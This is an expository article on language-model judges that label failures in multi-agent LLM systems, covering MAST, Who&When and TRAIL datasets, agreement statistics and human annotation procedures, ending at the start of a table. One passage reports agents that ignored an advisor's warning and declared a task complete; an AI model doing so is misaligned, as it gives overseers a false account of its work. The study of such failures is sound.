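# Language-model judges as annotators of failures in multi-agent systems

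## Traces, judges and measures of agreement

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that work on one task by exchanging messages and calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Such systems fail often. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) reports failure rates between 41% and 86.7% on seven open-source systems, using models from 2024 and early 2025. After a failed run, the developer has to work out what went wrong from the trace, the written record of every message, tool call and result in order. A language-model judge is a separate model, outside the system, that reads the trace in the developer's place. Its prompt contains the trace and an instruction to label the failure as a human expert would.

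In this invented trace, a user asks for the difference in height, in metres, between two dams, Arden and Bellmere. Three agents work on the question, and each row of the table is one step, meaning one agent's turn.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Splits the task into two look-ups and a subtraction |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens a page about a town called Arden, notices the mix-up and leaves |
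| 3 | Searcher | Finds the Arden dam and reports a height of 180 metres |
| 4 | Searcher | Finds the Bellmere dam, listed at 492 feet, and reports "492" |
| 5 | Coder | Subtracts 180 from 492 and returns 312 |
| 6 | Planner | Accepts the result and gives the user the answer, 312 metres |

Since 492 feet is 150 metres, the right answer is 30. An annotator can attach three labels to this failure.

One is the failure category, a type of failure from a fixed list. Cemri and colleagues' list, MAST, has 14 categories, which they call "failure modes". One of them, information withholding, applies when an agent fails to share data that could affect another agent's decisions. It fits here because the searcher knew the unit and left it out. Two others also fit, because the coder did not ask which unit it had been given and the planner did not check the result. MAST allows several categories on one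 trace, so labelling a trace amounts to answering 14 yes-or-no questions about it.

The other two labels are the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines them through a counterfactual. A mistaken action is decisive if the run would succeed when that action is replaced with a correct one, the earlier steps are left unchanged and the later steps are allowed to adjust. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest is the decisive step. In the dam trace, a correction at step 4, 5 or 6 would have made the run succeed, so the decisive step is step 4 and the responsible agent is the searcher. Opening the wrong page at step 2 was also a mistake, but correcting it would only have avoided one page visit.

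### What a judge receives and returns

Three datasets supply most of the evidence on how well judges do this work, and each goes with a different prompt.

MAST-Data, which Cemri and colleagues released with their taxonomy, contains 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Each trace is labelled with the MAST categories found in it. They use OpenAI's o1 model as the judge. The prompt contains the trace, the category definitions and a few examples labelled by human experts, and the model returns the categories it finds, with a reason. They also distribute the judge as a small Python library. The sample input in its documentation is a three-line trace in which one agent needs the sum of 1 and 1, another answers 3, and the first thanks it and declares the task complete. The library marks each failure mode as detected or not, and returns a summary, a count of failures and a verdict on whether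 the system completed its task.

Who&When, the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, consists of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each annotated with the responsible agent, the decisive step and an explanation in plain language. The judge receives the question and the log, and in half of the experiments also the correct answer. Given that the dams differ by 30 metres, the judge can immediately identify 312 as wrong and look for the step that introduced the error, whereas without the answer it has to detect the missing unit from the question and log alone. Zhang and colleagues treat the version with the answer as the normal case in development, where teams test on questions whose answers they know, but a system in daily use has no answer key.

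With their simplest prompt, the judge reads the whole log at once and returns an agent's name, a step number and a reason. It has to name an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. It also has to give the step at which the guilty agent *first* made a mistake, which differs slightly from the definition of the decisive step. A judge that took this wording literally would pick step 2 in the dam trace, the visit to the wrong page, and would be marked wrong.

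TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 traces from single-agent and multi-agent systems, in which human annotators marked 841 errors by category and location, an average of 5.68 per trace. The judge must find all of them, whether or not they caused the run to fail. It receives the raw log and a taxonomy with short explanations, but not the correct answer. For each error it returns the category, the location, a quotation as evidence, a description and an impact rating of low, medium or high. The location is a "span", TRAIL's unit for one logged operation such as a model call or a tool call, and a single step may contain several spans.

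On the dam trace, this procedure would probably produce two entries, a low-impact retrieval error at step 2 and a high-impact error at step 4. TRAIL's taxonomy has no category for withheld information, so the step 4 error would have to go under something like misinterpretation of a tool's output. Two annotators who agree completely about what happened in a run can still label it differently if they use different taxonomies.

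### The cost of reading traces

The main reason to automate this work is to save labour. The traces behind MAST averaged over 15,000 lines. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours on 150 of them, a total of at least 120 hours, or about 48 minutes a trace. Part of that time went into inventing the categories, so labelling against a finished list should be faster, but still slow. Three experts later needed about ten hours just to settle their disagreements over three rounds of five traces each.

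The judge cost $1.80 a trace on average, ranging from $0.37 for one framework to $4.14 for another, depending on the length of the traces. Weighting by the number of traces from each framework gives a total of roughly $2,900 for MAST-Data. At 48 minutes a trace, people would need about 1,300 hours to read the same traces.

Human annotation was also laborious for the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators spent a total of 84 hours on 184 failures. Deshpande and colleagues paid $12.66 a trace for 30 to 40 minutes of annotation, and repeated checking by other researchers brought the total time to about two hours a trace. These comparisons are all somewhat unfair to the humans, because a judge's price leaves out the cost of the expert labels still needed to evaluate the judge.

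### Scoring a judge on failure categories

To score a judge, researchers compare its output with reference labels, the labels that human experts gave to the same traces. For a single failure category every trace then falls into one of four cells. Suppose experts and a judge have both labelled 100 traces for information withholding (the numbers are invented):

| | Experts: present | Experts: absent | Total |
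|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: present | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Judge: absent | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Six measures summarise such a table.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all traces on which judge and experts agree | 85/100 = 0.85 |
| Precision | Share of the judge's "present" labels that are right | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of the true cases that the judge flags | 15/20 = 0.75 |
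| Specificity | Share of the non-cases that the judge leaves unflagged | 70/80 = 0.875 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0.57 |

Kappa needs a formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, which is the accuracy, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own overall rate of "present" labels but assigned them without regard to the trace. The experts label 20% of traces "present" and the judge 25%. By chance both would choose "present" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of traces and "absent" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so pₑ is 0.65. The judge's kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

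Correcting for chance matters most when a category is rare. Among 400 traces from systems built on two open-source models, Cemri and colleagues' judge found information withholding in two. If that count is right, a program that always answered "absent" would have an accuracy of 99.5% (398 out of 400) and perfect specificity. Its sensitivity would be zero, and so would its kappa, because its expected chance agreement with the experts (pₑ) is also 0.995. High accuracy on a rare category is therefore almost no evidence that a judge can detect it, and a paper that reports only accuracy, averaged over many rare categories, may show little more than that the categories are rare.

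Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common the category is. The judge from the table has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.875. If the same judge labels a population in which only 2% of traces show the failure, accuracy rises slightly to 0.87, but kappa drops from 0.57 to 0.16 and precision from 0.60 to 0.11. This happens because there are now far more traces without the failure for each trace that has it. Kappas from different datasets, or for different categories in one dataset, are thus hard to compare unless the categories are about equally common, and verbal scales that call some range of kappa "substantial" are conventions. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence in this way, as long as the cases are about equally hard to recognise.

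### Scoring agents and steps

The usual scores for identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step are simpler. Agent-level accuracy is the share of traces in which the judge names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names exactly the right step. The step is harder to identify. Exactly one agent acts at each step, so a judge that finds the right step has also found the right agent, but a judge that finds the right agent may still miss the step because an agent can act at several. In the dam trace, for example, the searcher took three of the six steps.

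A judge also has more steps than agents to choose from, and the gap widens as runs get longer. Who&When has two parts. In one, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for each question, and the logs have at most four agents and 5 to 10 steps. In the other, all failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed general-purpose system, and the logs have at most five agents but up to 130 steps.

Exact scoring also gives no credit for a near miss. A judge that blames the coder's subtraction at step 5 has pointed a developer to within one line of the fault, but it scores the same zero as a judge that blames step 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report scores with a tolerance. On the Magentic-One logs, counting any guess within five steps of the right one as correct raised one judging method's score from about 4% to 43%. Some of that gain comes from the width of the window, which covers up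 to 11 steps, most of a short log, and would raise the score of blind guesses too.

How good a score is depends on how well random guessing would do. In the dam trace, random guessing finds the right agent one time in three and the right step one time in six. For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues report that random guessing is right 29.1% of the time for agents and 19.1% for steps on the automatically assembled teams, and 12.0% and 4.2% on Magentic-One. A step-level accuracy of 10% would therefore be about half of chance on the automatically assembled teams and more than twice chance on Magentic-One.

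The published chance baseline of 12% for Magentic-One looks too low, because a uniform guess among at most five agents is right at least 20% of the time on average. A judge's lead over chance on those logs is therefore probably smaller than it appears. Uniform guessing is also a weak baseline. Human annotators blamed Magentic-One's web-browsing agent more often than any other, so a program that always named that agent, the counterpart of the one that always answers "absent", would beat a uniform guess without reading any logs.

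### A label for one trace and a rate for many

Every measure so far concerns single traces, which is what the developer of the dam system needs. If the judge wrongly attributes the failure to the coder, the developer rewrites the wrong prompt. Other users of judges want a rate, such as the share of runs in which agents withhold information, to decide what to fix first or to compare two systems. A judge can be poor at labeling single traces and adequate at estimating rates, or the reverse.

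In the table of 100 traces, the judge got 15 labels wrong, but it estimated the failure rate at 25%, only five points above the experts' 20%, because its five misses offset half of its ten false alarms. With only five false alarms, its estimate would have matched the experts' rate exactly, although ten labels would still have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in real data. On the Magentic-One logs, all three of their judging methods agreed with the human experts on which agent was most often responsible for failures, although each method was often wrong about individual runs.

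A judge can also overestimate how common a failure is. When only 2% of traces show the failure, the judge from the table labels 87% of all traces correctly, but its labels give a failure rate of nearly 14%, about seven times too high. Misses and false alarms cancel only when there are equally many of each. For a judge with fixed sensitivity and specificity, that happens at a single prevalence, which for this judge is a third of all traces.

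## How human experts made the reference labels

A judge's score measures its agreement with particular people who followed a particular procedure. Where those people were unsure, or would have disagreed had they worked separately, a judge can lose points for a good answer. MAST-Data, Who&When and TRAIL each used a different procedure for human labelling, and only the MAST paper reports a chance-corrected measure of agreement among its experts.

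### Failure categories in MAST

Cemri and colleagues started without a list of categories. The six experts noted the failures they saw in the 150 traces, and kept comparing and regrouping their notes until further traces yielded nothing new. This gave them a first draft of the taxonomy. To test whether different people would apply it the same way, three experts separately labelled five traces drawn at random from the same collection, compared their labels and resolved the differences by discussion. They then revised the taxonomy, rewording definitions and adding, merging or dropping categories. They did this three times, on 15 traces in all, until agreement was high. Cemri and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88 "in the final rounds".

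That figure comes from three people who had already argued over earlier traces and rewritten the definitions to settle those arguments. It is good evidence that a trained group can apply MAST consistently, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer could do so with only the written definitions. A judge is closer to the newcomer, since its prompt contains the definitions and a few examples but none of the discussion.

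The sample is also small. With five traces and 14 categories, each expert made 70 yes-or-no decisions a round. Information withholding makes up less than 1% of the failure labels in MAST-Data, so it may never have come up in the 15 traces. If it didn't, the kappa of 0.88 is no evidence of how well the experts agreed on its definition.

Teams that publish their agreement from before any discussion report lower numbers. The annotators for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), another taxonomy of agent failures, began at a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, mostly because of ambiguous boundary cases and differing interpretations of fine-grained failure types. In a later check against the original annotations, kappa for the failure type was 0.65 on failures collected from GitHub. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems using four broad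 categories, and could assign several to the same failure. All three chose exactly the same categories for 52% of the failures. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two annotators, was 0.57 for the whole set and 0.37 for the least reliable category. An exact match on a set is a stricter test than agreement on one category at a time, and the taxonomies differ, so these results don't show that MAST's definitions are worse than they look, but they do suggest that a good part of the 0.88 came from the discussions.

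Cemri and colleagues also report a second kappa, 0.79, but describe it inconsistently. In the introduction, they give it directly after the judge's score for agreement with the experts, writing that they "additionally validated applicability on two additional unseen MAS and benchmarks". Most readers would take this as the judge's agreement with experts on new systems. In section 3.4, they attribute the same number to "an additional human IAA round on these out-of-domain traces", where IAA means inter-annotator agreement. The traces came from OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems not used to build the taxonomy.

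The account in section 3.4 is more specific, and it fits the size of the human-labelled set that the team released. Three experts labelled each of the 21 traces in that set. The three rounds of revision used 15 of them, which leaves six for a further round. If 0.79 is a figure for humans, it is a better guide than 0.88 to what experts achieve with the finished definitions, because the team made no further changes to them. It would still rest on only about six traces.

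### The formal definition of the decisive step

The labels in Who&When answer a different question, and Zhang and colleagues state it as a formula. A run τ is a sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a mistake by agent i at step t, τ′ stands for the run that would have followed from a correct action. Then

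Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

C(τ) = all pairs (i, t) for which Δ(i, t) = 1

(i*, t*) = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t

C(τ) is the set of mistakes whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the dam trace, these are the mistakes at steps 4, 5 and 6.

Two independent errors make the definition harder to apply. Suppose that the page on the Arden dam actually lists 210 metres and that the searcher misread it as 180 at step 3, before leaving out the unit at step 4. The right answer is now 210 − 150 = 60 metres. Correcting one step at a time, with the other agents behaving as before, gives this:

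| Step corrected | What the system then computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (searcher reports 210) | 492 − 210 = 282 | Fails |
| 4 (searcher reports 150 metres) | 180 − 150 = 30 | Fails |
| 5 (coder spots the feet and converts them) | 180 − 150 = 30 | Fails |
| 6 (planner has both figures checked again) | 210 − 150 = 60 | Succeeds |

On this reading, the decisive step is step 6, and the planner is responsible for a failure that began with two errors by the searcher. If checking sources is not the planner's job, C(τ) is empty, so the run has no decisive step.

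Zhang and colleagues' wording allows another reading, because the later actions are to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this removes every later error too, so correcting step 3 is enough and the searcher is responsible. But the same reading would also make the harmless visit to the wrong page at step 2 decisive, since a run that is correct from step 2 onwards must succeed. A sensible annotator will choose an interpretation between the two, and different annotators may choose different ones.

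### How three experts labelled Who&When

Zhang and colleagues divided the 184 failure logs equally among three experts, so each log initially had one annotator. The annotator recorded the responsible agent, the step and a reason, and marked the label as certain or uncertain. The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes per log. The work was difficult partly because the logs did not always contain enough information to decide a case. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, the annotator had to visit the same sites to check whether the information was there.

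Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. In a second round, the experts discussed these labels until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. In a third round, each expert reviewed a colleague's labels, and the group discussed any discrepancy until it reached a consensus.

This design cannot yield a kappa, because the experts did not all label the same logs from scratch. Zhang and colleagues plot how often the experts disagreed before discussion, but only for the uncertain labels. When an expert felt sure of a label, one colleague checked it. People who review an answer tend to accept it more readily than they would have produced it themselves, so a confident mistake had a fair chance of going uncorrected.

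The experts also judged from the logs whether a correct action would have saved the run, without replacing the action and running the system again. Even a re-run would not have settled every case, because language-model agents can behave differently each time they run. A correction might lead to success on one attempt and failure on the next, but the formula treats the outcome as fixed once the action is corrected.

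The experts' written guideline also differs from the formula. They were to choose the agent first, picking the one that had made "the most serious mistake" if several had erred, and then choose the first step at which that agent went wrong. The formula goes by time and ignores seriousness. In the original dam trace, the formula gives step 4, but an annotator who thinks the planner's failure to check an absurd answer was worse than a missing unit would choose step 6 under the guideline. The guideline also allowed the experts "some subjectivity" and, like the judge's prompt, required them to name an agent in every case.

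### Second readings of the same logs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-annotated 29 of the 30 Magentic-One logs whose questions come from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants. They left out one log because its question was ambiguous. They judged the published label uncertain in 14 logs, some for more than one reason. In nine, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with possible errors of its own. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was to blame. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step.

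If the reviewers are right about those seven, a judge that made no mistakes would match at most 22 of the 29 published steps, or 76%. The reviewers can also make mistakes, so their count is only a second opinion.

Ma and colleagues then compared the accuracy of two judges on the two groups of logs. GPT-4o named the published step in 24% of the uncertain cases and 44% of the others, and GPT-5 did so in 7% and 53%. (A sentence in their appendix states the reverse, apparently by mistake.) The gap for GPT-5 is large, but the groups had only 14 and 15 logs. Runs with several attempts also tend to be long, and long runs are harder to judge even when the labels are good. The researchers first suspected the labels while comparing them with the models' answers, so they may have been quicker to doubt a label that the models had missed. Poor labels probably explain part of the judges' low scores, but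 these numbers cannot show how large a part.

For another paper, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), annotators marked the "origin" of the failure in 88 Who&When runs, meaning the earliest step at which the task state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. The team did not expect the origin always to match the decisive step. In the dam trace with two errors, for example, the origin is step 3 even if step 6 is read as the decisive step. The team therefore treats an origin at or before the published step as compatible with it, and only a later origin as a real disagreement.

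Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that a developer cannot reliably assign blame for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because the logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Annotators cannot fix this problem by discussing the cases.

Chen and colleagues also built a dataset, TraceElephant, with 220 failures and complete traces, and measured agreement before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. These values are the closest available estimate of how well independent experts would have agreed on Who&When, although its incomplete logs should make agreement harder.

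In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators picked the same point of failure in 396 of the 536 cases, and at least two did in 514. That works out to two annotators agreeing about 81% of the time on average. If researchers scored a human expert against one colleague's labels, as they would score a judge, the expert would be marked wrong on roughly one location in five.

Higher agreement figures may depend on which traces they cover. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls the search for the decisive error "inherently ambiguous" in long traces and has three people label each trace. For one part of its data, it reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 on the step where the decisive error occurs, but this covers only the traces it kept, on which at least two of the three people agreed. Dropping the traces on which all three disagreed is reasonable for building a clean test set, but it raises the measured agreement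 and makes the benchmark easier than the failures developers encounter.

Some newer datasets rely on experts for only a minority of their labels. *ReCast* (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) each identify the root-cause step in 1,496 failures. Where at least two agreed, in 1,112 cases, their answer became the label, and people reviewed the remaining 384. All three agreed in 766 cases, about half. This takes far less expert time than spending 27 minutes on each log, but a high score on such labels mostly shows that a judge agrees with other judges, and models can make the same mistakes.

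### Whether a failure has a single culprit

Ma and colleagues do not think better annotators would solve the problem. They argue that the search for one responsible agent and step is often ill-posed, because several different corrections could each have repaired the run.

One of the logs they re-examined, a run with 93 steps and four attempts at the task, shows how this happens. In the first attempt, the web-browsing agent did not scroll to the bottom of a page as instructed, and the published label attributes the failure to this mistake, at step 32. In the second, the system tried a calendar on the website. The orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Both agents made a mistake, and a correct action by either might have put the attempt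 back on track. Two more attempts followed, until a content filter blocked a call to the underlying model and ended the run. The blocked call was not any agent's mistake. In another log, the reviewers found no obvious error at the labelled step, step 4, and the run ended at step 24 with the same kind of blocked call.

One reply is the earliest-step rule, which guarantees a unique answer whenever C(τ) has any members. A benchmark needs unique answers for exact scoring. But the rule is a convention. In the run with four attempts, the first attempt is more to blame than the third only because it came earlier, and a developer might get more from fixing the third. The rule also doesn't help when no single correction is enough, as in the first three rows of the table above.

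Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If a later agent is explicitly tasked with catching errors, an earlier mistake is still recoverable, so they blame the step where the later agent fails to catch it. If the planner in the original dam trace had the job of verifying results, the label would be the searcher at step 4 under Zhang and colleagues' rule and the planner at step 6 under Chen and colleagues' rule. Both rules are defensible, but a judge whose prompt follows one will lose points on labels that follow the other.

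A second reply is to score with a tolerance, accepting any answer within a few steps of the label. This works well when the dispute is over neighbouring steps, such as whether the fault lay in the orchestrator's instruction or in the click that followed, but not when it is over separate attempts. In the 93-step run, the mistakes in the first and second attempts are about 20 steps apart, and the widest tolerance Zhang and colleagues tried was five steps.

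The remaining option is to accept any answer from a set. The formula already defines such a set, C(τ), which contains every correction that would have worked, but Who&When records only one agent and step for each log. Ma and colleagues get a similar effect by testing answers instead of comparing them with a label. They split a run into its attempts and have a model propose a faulty step in each. The system then edits the orchestrator's plan or message at that step and reruns from there. This turned 18% of the failures on AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web tasks, and 28% of those on GAIA into successes. It confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of the proposed explanations. The method also requires a system that can restart from the middle of a run, and a single successful rerun may be partly luck.

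The objection affects some parts of Who&When more than others. Ma and colleagues examined only long Magentic-One logs, and still found 15 of the 29 labels sound. The automatically assembled teams account for 126 of the 184 failures, and their logs have at most ten steps, which leaves little room for several separate attempts. It is more reasonable to assume a single culprit in those logs, though two agents can share the blame in a short exchange too. MAST avoids the difficulty because a trace can have several categories, none of which identifies an agent.

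### Error locations in TRAIL

TRAIL also avoids it, because its annotators marked every error they found instead of having to choose among them. Deshpande and colleagues employed four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging. The annotators went through each trace span by span, and machine-learning researchers then checked their work in four rounds.

Deshpande and colleagues assessed agreement between annotators on 63 traces and describe it as high. The figures, in appendix A.7, are revision rates. Reviewers changed 5.63% of the 444 spans in 30 traces from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, and 5.31% of the 697 spans in 33 traces from GAIA, or about 62 of the 1,141 spans in total.

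A revision rate is a weaker measure of agreement than a kappa. The reviewers were looking at existing labels, and most spans contain no error, so it was easy to leave the labels unchanged. Across the dataset, 575 of 1,987 spans (29%) contain at least one error. At that rate, about 330 of the reviewed spans would contain errors, and if all 62 changes fell on those, the reviewers altered nearly one in five of them. The true share is probably lower, because some changes may have added error labels to spans that had none, but the 5% revision rate still makes the labels look more settled than they are. The changes were also concentrated in categories that require judgement, especially unfounded statements and needlessly repeated tool calls.

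*Introducing TRAIL*, a blog post by Patronus AI, where Deshpande and colleagues work, gives an average of 110 "annotation minutes" per trace, about three times the paper's figure for the first reading. The company's figure includes checking, since four 20-minute rounds added to the first reading bring the total to 110 minutes for a GAIA trace and 120 for a SWE-bench trace.

Despite this checking, the error locations were inconsistent. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which used TRAIL's labels, reports that annotators sometimes placed an error on the span of a tool call and at other times placed a related error on the span of a model call. It also reports labels whose written justification contradicts the text in the marked span. It gives examples but no overall count, so it is unclear how common these problems are. Inconsistent locations affect scoring because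 TRAIL's joint accuracy requires both the right category and the right location. In the dam trace, an annotator could place the missing-unit error on the tool call that returned "492 feet" or on the model call that shortened it to "492". A judge that understood the error but chose the other span would get no joint-accuracy credit for it.

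## Agreement between judge and experts on failure categories

Disagreements about where a failure occurred or who is to blame for it don't affect a judge that labels only failure categories, but the judge can still score lower when two categories are hard to tell apart. Cemri and colleagues built the MAST judge for this narrower task and published scores comparing its labels with those of human experts.

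### How the MAST judge works

OpenAI's o1 answers yes or no for each of the 14 failure categories, which fall into three groups. Its prompt contains the category definitions and a few expert-labelled examples.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
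| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | Ending too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

On the dam trace, the judge should answer "yes" to three categories, but one of them, missing or incomplete verification, is debatable. The planner accepted 312 metres without comment, and an annotator who regards that as a check that went wrong would choose "incorrect verification" instead. A disagreement here between the judge and the annotator would count as two errors, a miss and a false alarm.

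The labels of MAST-Data come from this judge, and Cemri and colleagues release the experts' labels as a separate file.

### The published scores and the counts behind them

To validate the judge, Cemri and colleagues ran it with and without the labelled examples on traces from the agreement studies that they had kept out of the prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
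| Without examples | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| With examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.833 | 0.77 |

These scores cover all 14 categories together, so each decision they count is a yes-or-no judgment about one category in one trace. The team does not report how many decisions were "present" and how many were "absent", but the scores determine the proportions. The figures below are calculated from the published scores with examples.

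1. Let p be the share of decisions on which the experts answered "present". With a sensitivity of 0.77, the judge's hits make up 0.77p of all decisions and its misses 0.23p.
2. With a precision of 0.833, hits are 83.3% of the judge's "present" answers and false alarms the other 16.7%. False alarms therefore make up 0.77p × 0.167 / 0.833, or about 0.154p.
3. Misses and false alarms together come to 0.384p. An accuracy of 0.94 means that 6% of decisions are wrong, so 0.384p = 0.06 and p is about 0.156.

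Per 1,000 decisions, that gives this table:

| | Experts: present | Experts: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: present | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| Judge: absent | 36 | 820 | 856 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

The published kappa of 0.77 provides an independent check, because the three steps did not use it. Chance agreement in this table is 0.156 × 0.144 + 0.844 × 0.856, or about 0.745, which gives a kappa of about 0.765, close to the published value. The scores without examples imply nearly the same share of "present" decisions, about 16.4%, as expected if the team used the same traces for both tests.

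With examples, the judge's specificity is 820/844, or about 97%, and its accuracy is 94%. A program that always answered "absent" would have an accuracy of about 84%, so the judge improves on it by ten points with examples and by only about five without them. Per 1,000 decisions, the examples reduced misses from about 62 to 36 and false alarms from about 48 to 24.

A developer who reads the labels of one trace relies on 14 decisions by the judge, any of which can be wrong. Experts mark about 2.2 categories per trace. The judge misses about one category for every two traces and adds about one false category for every three. If errors were independent, a judge with 94% accuracy per decision would label about 42% of traces (0.94¹⁴) entirely correctly. Errors probably cluster in difficult traces, which would make the actual share somewhat higher.

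### What a pooled score on a small sample can support

If the team tested the judge on all 21 human-labelled traces, that would be 294 decisions, about 46 of them "present". A sensitivity of 0.77 on 46 cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.89. The true uncertainty is larger, since decisions about the same trace are not independent. The kappa of 0.77 is close to the 0.79 that probably describes agreement among the experts themselves, but this sample is too small to show that the judge is as good as an expert.

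The actual test may have been smaller. In the released human data, the experts' three rounds of revision use drafts of the taxonomy with 17 or 18 categories. Only the final round, with about six traces, uses the finished 14. Six traces with 14 categories each give 84 decisions. If the judge made 10 hits, 3 misses, 2 false alarms and 69 correct "absent" answers, its accuracy would be 0.940, sensitivity 0.769, precision 0.833 and kappa 0.765, which are the published scores with examples. With 8 hits, 5 misses and 4 false alarms, the scores would match those published without examples, except that precision would be 0.67 instead of 0.68.

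This is an inference from rounded numbers, and 12 or 18 traces with the same proportions would fit equally well. But if the judge's sensitivity is based on 13 true cases, its 95% interval is about 50% to 92%.

Even with 46 true cases, there would be only about three per category on average, too few to score the categories separately. A category as rare as information withholding may not have appeared, in which case a judge that could never detect it would still have scored 0.77.

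Pooling the categories also raises kappa by itself. Suppose that seven categories each occur in 30% of traces and the other seven in 2%, and that a judge ignores the trace and answers "present" at random at each category's rate. Its kappa within every category is zero. Over all 14 together, it agrees with the experts on 77% of decisions, while the agreement expected by chance is 73%, which gives a kappa of about 0.15. That kappa comes entirely from knowing which categories are common. Real categories also differ in frequency, so this effect probably accounts for some of the MAST judge's 0.77, but it can't account for most of it.

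Cemri and colleagues also warn that an automated annotator may confuse categories with similar symptoms, and they report correlations between categories of up to 0.63. A correlation that high could mean that the failures really occur together, as when an agent that loses the conversation history starts repeating steps, or that the judge is labeling one failure as two. Only expert labels for those categories could show which explanation is right, and the validation set is too small for that.

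### Other judges that use the MAST categories

Other teams have applied MAST with newer models. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a cheap model does the work and can consult a stronger one. The study used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label more than 1,600 failed runs on programming, command-line and customer-service tasks. For each run, the judge listed every MAST category that occurred and picked one as the primary failure.

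To check the judge, Sowietzki and colleagues labelled 40 of the runs by hand and chose the same primary category as the judge in 35 of them (87.5%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 95%). They compare this with the 94% accuracy of the original MAST judge, but the tasks differ. The original judge makes 14 yes-or-no decisions per trace, and "absent" is usually right. Picking the one correct category out of 14 is harder, since a random guess would succeed 7% of the time. But if two or three categories account for most primary failures, as they may, a judge could do well by favouring them. The team reports no kappa to correct for this.

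Agreement also varied between versions of the system, from 10 out of 10 when the cheap model worked alone or consulted the advisor at every opportunity, to 8 out of 10 when the strong model did everything, and 7 out of 10 for the team's own method of deciding when to consult. With ten runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, they would distort the team's comparison of how the versions fail, which relies on these labels. The judge was also the same model as the advisor, so it was labelling failures in which its own advice played a part.

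The hand check did support one of the judge's categories, ignoring another agent's input. In every checked run where the advisor's last message warned that the work was off track, the cheap model received the warning, changed nothing, and declared the task complete. Lost messages therefore don't explain these failures, and the judge's label was accurate.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used Anthropic's Claude for all of its annotation, including the origins of failures in the Who&When runs. A separate instance of the model read each of 96 traces in full and assigned MAST categories along with other labels. Claude assigned 2.9 categories per run, compared with 2.2 by the experts in the MAST validation. The runs may have contained more failures, or Claude may have assigned categories more readily. Telling which would require expert labels on the same runs. Claude rated its own confidence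 as high for 38 records, medium for 55 and low for two.

The same team found that one MAST category can cover errors with different origins, so a developer may not know what to fix even when the category label is correct.

Reference labels can also come from planted failures. *Aegis* (2025) injects errors that match particular MAST categories into runs of multi-agent systems, so the correct label is known. Three experts who could not see those labels each assigned one of the 14 categories to 100 runs, and *Aegis* reports that their agreement with the planted labels was comparable to the kappas in the MAST paper. This suggests that people can tell the categories apart when a run contains a clear example of one. Planted errors are probably easier to recognise than natural ones, since each was designed to fit a definition. *Aegis* argues that its runs are realistic because they mix with MAST-Data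 and Who&When traces in a plot of textual similarity, but traces with similar text can differ considerably in how hard they are to diagnose.

### Differences between categories

Studies with larger samples, or with shorter lists of categories, show how much a pooled score can hide about individual categories. *ToolFailBench* (2026) classifies the mistakes agents make when using tools. Its annotators include two language-model judges: a Qwen model that follows a decision tree and a GLM model that must collect evidence before choosing a label. The table gives the agreement among its annotators by category. The last column, calculated from the raw agreement and kappa, shows how common a category must be for those two values to occur together.

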